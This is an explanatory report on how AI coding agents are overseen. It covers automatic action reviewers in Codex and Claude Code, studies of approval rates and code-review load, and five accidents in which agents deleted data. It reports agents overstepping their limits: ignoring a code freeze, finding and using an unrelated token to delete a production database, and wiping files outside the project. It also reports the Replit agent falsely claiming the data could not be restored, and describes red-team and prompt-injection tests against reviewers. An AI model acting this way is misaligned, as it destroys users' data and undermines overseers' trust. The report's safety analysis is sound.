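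*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, and the other three had to wait for a person.

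In tests on invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far, such as sending data where the user hadn't meant it to go. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. It is also not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Another limit, which matters more for ordinary work, is that auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. If the shop extended the sandbox to include the live database, commands to that database would run without review. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need approval, but the same adjustment can let a dangerous action run without review.

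### From prompts to automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Business customers on other plans at first had to switch it on themselves. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's agent kit and the configuration for American health data still start in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

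Anthropic argues mainly that people had stopped reading permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. Codex's Auto-review, an automatic reviewer that doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. The contrast between approval rates for commands and plans is more informative, but it could also arise because plans contain more to disagree with. A developer can reject a plan over a design choice but has little reason to object to a command that lists some files.

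Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts weren't working. About 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed tools such as Python that can do almost anything. It is unclear whether those percentages are of all users or only those with a rule. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python".

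Auto mode, the new default, adds a check for people who had turned approval prompts off. But it may not reach many of them, because anyone who had already chosen a default keeps it unless they accept an offer to switch.

Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents work without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. On business plans, people who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't, but the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it.

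### The same dangerous command, shown to a person and a reviewer

To compare people directly with the action reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the action reviewer.

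The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The number that both rejected and the number that both allowed can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
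| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the reviewer and the person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the reviewer alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

People refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. If they had been equally likely to notice any of the commands, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the reviewer were probably also harder for people to recognise.

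A person could still be useful as a second check. The testers had to answer prompts throughout the session, and the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Somebody who sees one prompt a day, with a note on why the reviewer was unsure, might do much better, but the study didn't test this.

The testers also had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own code and no real customers depended on it. A developer at the shop would surely be more alert to a command that named the shop's own address table. But even at three times the testers' catch rate, people working on their own projects would catch about 41%, less than half the reviewer's share.

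The reviewer's 89% result also has weaknesses. Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look reasonable. The announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this test, but the 0.4% rate from the earlier test suggests that the reviewer doesn't succeed just by blocking everything.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an action reviewer is better than constant approval prompts, but he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

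### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. It separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent did harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

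The sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The sessions also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Developers may keep manual mode for their riskiest work, as Chad Kunsman at Gusto does for production infrastructure, and that would make manual approval look less effective than it is. The difference in session length could have the opposite effect. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each has more chances to go wrong, and the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the reviewer.

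Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the reviewer before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious instructions in material the agent reads could make it do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

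The second result shows little about Claude Code's reviewer, because the latest Claude models themselves resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts even without it. In Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without Auto-review, so that reviewer seems to have made a much bigger difference. These figures may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published them.

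Auto mode therefore looks safer than having most people answer approval prompts, but it may not be safer than having a careful engineer answer them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Twice as many pull requests

None of these checks is meant to find out whether the code is right. An agent could release the shop's changes in the wrong order without running any dangerous commands, by writing a pull request that somebody merges too soon. Code review is meant to catch that, and reviewers now have many more changes to check.

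*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use Claude Code and, until February 2026, Cursor, with no token limit.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
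|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute only a factor of about 1.46 to AI use. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company was also unusually well suited to such tools.

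Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers responded mainly by approving more changes without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

People commented on more pull requests in total, even though the share with human comments fell to 21%. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with comments rose to about 1.7 times the original. But pull requests with no human review went from 11% to 32% of the total, so their number grew about ninefold.

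He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean much of the old review wasn't catching serious faults, or that the automatic reviews caught them instead. The measures are also crude, since they don't count outages or hard-to-maintain code, and a fault like the shop's renamed carrier heading might lead to a quick repair that nobody records as a reversal.

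More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%, interactive agents by 140%, and autonomous agents by 180%, with each figure including the effect of the earlier tools. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180% rise in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

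Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. If people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it, faster coding only shifts the delay to those steps. Review is an obvious candidate given what happened at He and colleagues' company, but the release figures don't separate its effect from other causes. Developers may also have put more changes into each release, or used agents for experiments they never meant to publish.

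### Agents that review code

Many companies now have agents do the first review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's system, which reviews each change with up to seven agents that specialise in areas such as security, performance and documentation. Another agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system can approve clean code and block a merge if it finds a serious problem. Cloudflare had used it on tens of thousands of changes by April 2026.

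A reviewing agent does better when it can see more than the changed lines. When OpenAI gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model found more critical problems with fewer false alarms. For the shop, the reviewer would need access to all four repositories.

The quality of these reviews is hard to judge. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, reports that even very experienced engineers had trouble telling whether a review comment was correct. The researcher adds that a reviewing agent often has to guess because it doesn't know the developer's intentions or have the full environment.

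In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software developer Danjou writes that he no longer reads most changes line by line. He has several agents look for different kinds of fault, and he settles their disagreements. The agents share a base model and therefore some blind spots, so he also relies on automatic checks that he has read himself. Finally, he asks whether a change fits what the company knows but never wrote down, such as that a customer left because of an earlier version of the same feature. The shop's monthly accounts report is another example of that kind of knowledge.

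Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But at least half the time, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI.

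Developers who used AI for review also had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. Overall, 56% of developers said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

### Understanding the code

Besides finding faults, code review helps developers learn what their colleagues are changing and helps junior developers learn from senior ones. This learning may not happen when an automatic reviewer catches the bugs.

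In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers agreed that review felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. For understanding their own codebase, 43% said review had become less helpful and 38% disagreed. One interviewee hesitated to automate his reviews because they were his "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

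Authors may also understand their own changes less well. Forty-nine percent of developers said authors had become worse at explaining their changes, while 26% said they had become better. One reviewer had stopped trusting colleagues' track records, because even an experienced engineer might submit code they had never read. When an author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out the reason for it from the code, which takes longer when the change is large. Sixty percent said they now saw oversized pull requests more often.

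The measures that developers found most helpful shift work back to the author. When developers chose the two best measures they had used or seen, 27% picked a review by the author, with or without an AI tool, before anyone else looks at the change, and 26% picked more information about what the author intended. For the shop, the specification could supply most of that information, including why the first database change must leave `zip` alone.

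In the survey, 71% of reviewers agreed that they now concentrated more on questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some did so because AI had fixed the small problems first, and others because they no longer had time for anything else. The second reason is less encouraging, since a small problem such as a wrong field name can stop the shop's checkout.

### Which decisions people still make

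People and agents already divided decisions similarly before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

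The checks in place determine which of the remaining decisions reach a person. A company can combine several checks, for example by using auto mode while the agent works and requiring human review before the merge.

| Arrangement | Decisions before the work | Decisions during the work | Decisions about the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | The goal and any allow rules | Whether to run each action that no rule covers | Whether to merge it |
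| An approved plan, then auto mode | The goal, the plan and which outside services to trust | What to do after repeated blocks | Whether it follows the plan and should merge |
| Codex sandbox with Auto-review | The goal, the folders and network the agent can reach, and the reviewer's policy | What to do when the agent stops, and whether to let it retry a refused action | Whether to merge it |
| No prompts, inside a container | The goal and everything the container can reach | None, unless somebody is watching | What may leave the container |
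| Reviewing agents, then a person | What the agents should look for | Which of their findings to act on | Whether it fits what the company knows but hasn't written down |
| Reviewing agents with automatic merging | Which kinds of change may skip human review | What to do when the agents block a change | None, unless something fails later |

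## What accidents show about the access granted in advance

Permission prompts and action reviewers sometimes let a destructive command through. The extent of the harm then depends on the access someone gave the agent before the work began. In five accidents between July 2025 and September 2026, agents doing ordinary coding work deleted databases, files and, reportedly, a running service, with no attacker involved.

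### Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building a web app with the agent on Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he wanted a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing.

The agent had direct access to the live database. In his account for SaaStr, the community he founded, Lemkin says he never imagined that the preview version and the live app would share one database. He also says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

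During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and responded by running destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Replit recovered the data.

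Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the main one. In a post quoted by SFist (2025), he wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this should never be possible. A separate development database would have prevented the loss, regardless of why the agent missed the warnings. Replit began separating the development and production databases within days.

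### Kiro: a 13-hour outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro fix a problem in Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers what they are spending. @IT, a Japanese technology site, describes the problem as a minor bug.

According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The service came back, and neither the newspaper nor Amazon mentions lost data.

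Amazon blames user error. It says someone misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

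Amazon's statement doesn't say what Kiro did, so the claim that it decided to delete the environment rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. If they are right, both explanations hold, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it over a smaller repair. A role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and review by a second engineer might have too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

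### PocketOS: a production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes a routine task that an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing on 24 April 2026 in staging, the test version of the product.

The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the live database in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway.

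The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms for their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote that account before Railway recovered the data. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has everything back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

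Both sides agree that the token was PocketOS's own and that the agent found it without help. They disagree about whether a token with fewer rights was available. Crane says every Railway token had full rights. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious.

That limit might not have been enough. If Crane needed the token for the live product's domains, a token restricted to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. The job required a token that could only change domains. From Abdelwahab's description, Railway seems to have offered such narrow permissions only to outside apps acting for a user. Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would have prevented the deletion, whatever the token's permissions.

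Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The rule the agent quoted was also about git commands, though the agent then wrote that deleting a volume was worse.

### Two deletions on developers' own computers

In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old repository. The agent had the same access to files as the developer. As Docker tells it, Claude Code ran this command:

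`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. The command deleted documents, family photos and saved passwords, and according to @IT the data could not be recovered. The story seems to come from one user, and Docker sells the kind of isolation that would have prevented the loss. But the command does what Docker says it does, and an agent confined to the project folder couldn't have deleted anything outside it.

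The larger case, from September 2026, began with 11 repair jobs on a developer's software for analysing stock-option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder called "mirror".

Claude Code could delete files inside and outside that folder. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other locations on the computer, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a Python script to clear the mirror. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live.

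Claude Code noticed and told the developer to stop and read what had happened, but by then it had also deleted Git's stored versions and history from the same disk. There was no remote copy, and none of the reports mentions a recovery.

A copy on GitHub, which people commenting on the case said the developer should have kept, probably wouldn't have saved most of the 48,218 files. Git's surviving index, its list of the files it tracks, had only 7,221 entries. A full backup on another machine would have covered them all. The developer could have prevented the deletion itself by running the agent in a container with a copy of the files, where the junctions couldn't have led to the originals.

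This account comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online. Users have made similar unverified complaints about other agents. One, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes the loss of about 240 gigabytes outside the project folder. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after the model acted against instructions.

### Which decision failed

| Accident | Goal | Tools | Access | Backup |
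|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Clear, with repeated warnings | Could run destructive database commands | Development work reached live data | Worked, though the agent said it wouldn't |
| Kiro | Exact wording unknown | Could reportedly delete a whole environment | Broader than expected | No data loss reported |
| PocketOS | Routine, with no request to delete anything | Could bypass the dashboard's delay on deletions | A powerful token in a readable file | Visible backups disappeared, but Railway recovered the data |
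| Home directory | Clear | A shell command with one wrong item | Everything the user could delete | Data reportedly unrecoverable |
| 48,218 files | Clear, with an order to leave the originals alone | A script that didn't recognise junctions | Live files as well as test files | No remote copy |

Access was a problem in every case, partly by definition, since an agent can't delete what it can't reach. A more useful question is whether the job needed that access. Designing a front end, working in staging, tidying a repository and rebuilding a test folder didn't require permission to delete live data. Kiro's case is less clear, because repairing a live service takes some power to change it. Requiring a second person's approval makes more sense there than removing the access.

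Better-worded instructions would probably have helped least, because Lemkin and the developer with the mirror had each told the agent what to leave alone, and PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration.

### Narrow credentials

A credential can be limited to one project or database, to certain operations, such as reading, or to a fixed period, such as an hour.

Narrow credentials reduce an agent's autonomy, because it is supposed to stop when it needs something they don't allow. But it may look for another token instead, as the PocketOS agent did because of a mismatch in its credentials. Narrow credentials therefore protect well only if the agent can't reach broader ones.

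Somebody should search the online shop's four repositories for passwords before the agent starts. The deployment settings are an obvious place to look, since the nightly job has to log in to the database. Railway's newer connection for agents avoids stored tokens. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token.

Limits on an agent don't restrict a person who has full access and follows the agent's advice. Amazon says that in a later incident on its shopping site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the underlying cause was that its systems let the engineering team's mistake have too wide an effect.

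### Separate test and live environments

An agent can safely make mistakes in a test environment if it can't reach the live one from there. In three of the accidents, the separation was weaker than it looked. Replit's preview and live apps shared a database. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent there could use a token that worked on production. The mirror was a separate folder, but it contained many routes back to the originals.

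The shop could make the same mistake if somebody built the test shop by copying the live settings. The copied nightly job might then send invented addresses to the real parcel carrier. Somebody could check for a shared database by adding a made-up customer to the test shop and looking for that customer in the live database, although this wouldn't reveal a connection to the carrier.

An agent needs less supervision inside a properly separated environment, so this safeguard can increase its autonomy. But the agent can't investigate a fault that occurs only with live data, and somebody else has to release its work. Somebody also has to keep the test copy up to date, or the agent will solve problems the live shop no longer has.

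### Operations that people can undo

A soft delete hides data and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the PocketOS accident, Railway added the same delay to the API. A soft delete reduces the agent's autonomy very little, because the agent can keep working while a person decides whether to reverse the deletion.

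Railway's dashboard also has staged changes, which collect proposed modifications and apply them only when somebody presses a button. This lets a person stop a mistake before it affects customers, but the agent has to wait.

Forty-eight hours is enough only if somebody notices the problem within that period. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. At the shop, a failed monthly accounts report might go unnoticed for weeks.

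The delay may also not cover deletions made by database commands. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. A reply said the cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API, where Railway had its own safeguards. Dropping the shop's `zip` column is also a database command, so the shop would still have to withdraw read permission first, as a trial.

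### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. It needs to be stored in another place, under an account whose password the agent can't find. Neither PocketOS's visible backups nor the developer's local Git history was independent.

Some databases can also be restored to a chosen moment. Railway calls this point-in-time recovery, and its version saves a continuous log of database changes in a separate storage area. If the shop's engineer drops `zip` at 14:05 and a forgotten program fails, the shop could restore the database as it was at 14:04 to a separate database and copy the column back. Returning the whole live database to 14:04 would lose every order placed since.

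Railway's documentation warns that restoring one of its ordinary volume backups removes any newer ones. An agent that picked the wrong backup could make things worse, so a person should do the restoring.

Backups don't restrict the agent while it works, but they don't prevent accidents. The rental firms had a chaotic Saturday even though Railway later recovered the data, and a backup wouldn't have prevented the outage at Amazon. A backup also can't recall a faulty file the shop has already sent to the parcel carrier.

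### No count of uneventful runs

These accidents can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Incident databases collect reports of harm, such as the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry on the Replit case. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, far more than a post about an agent correctly clearing a test folder would have drawn.

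The cases also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no supporting figures. According to the same report, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more severe than either incident it attributes to AI tools. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions gives rates of harmful actions, but it left out ordinary sessions too.

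Published stories probably overrepresent sudden deletions, which are easy to notice and describe. An agent that slowly filled a database with wrong postal codes might never be reported. People can also blame the wrong program at first. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding unsaved work, then found that one of their own tools was resetting the folder.

A single case can still reveal a specific weakness. PocketOS learned that a token made for managing domains could delete a production database. Other companies can check their own tokens for the same problem without knowing how often it leads to an accident.
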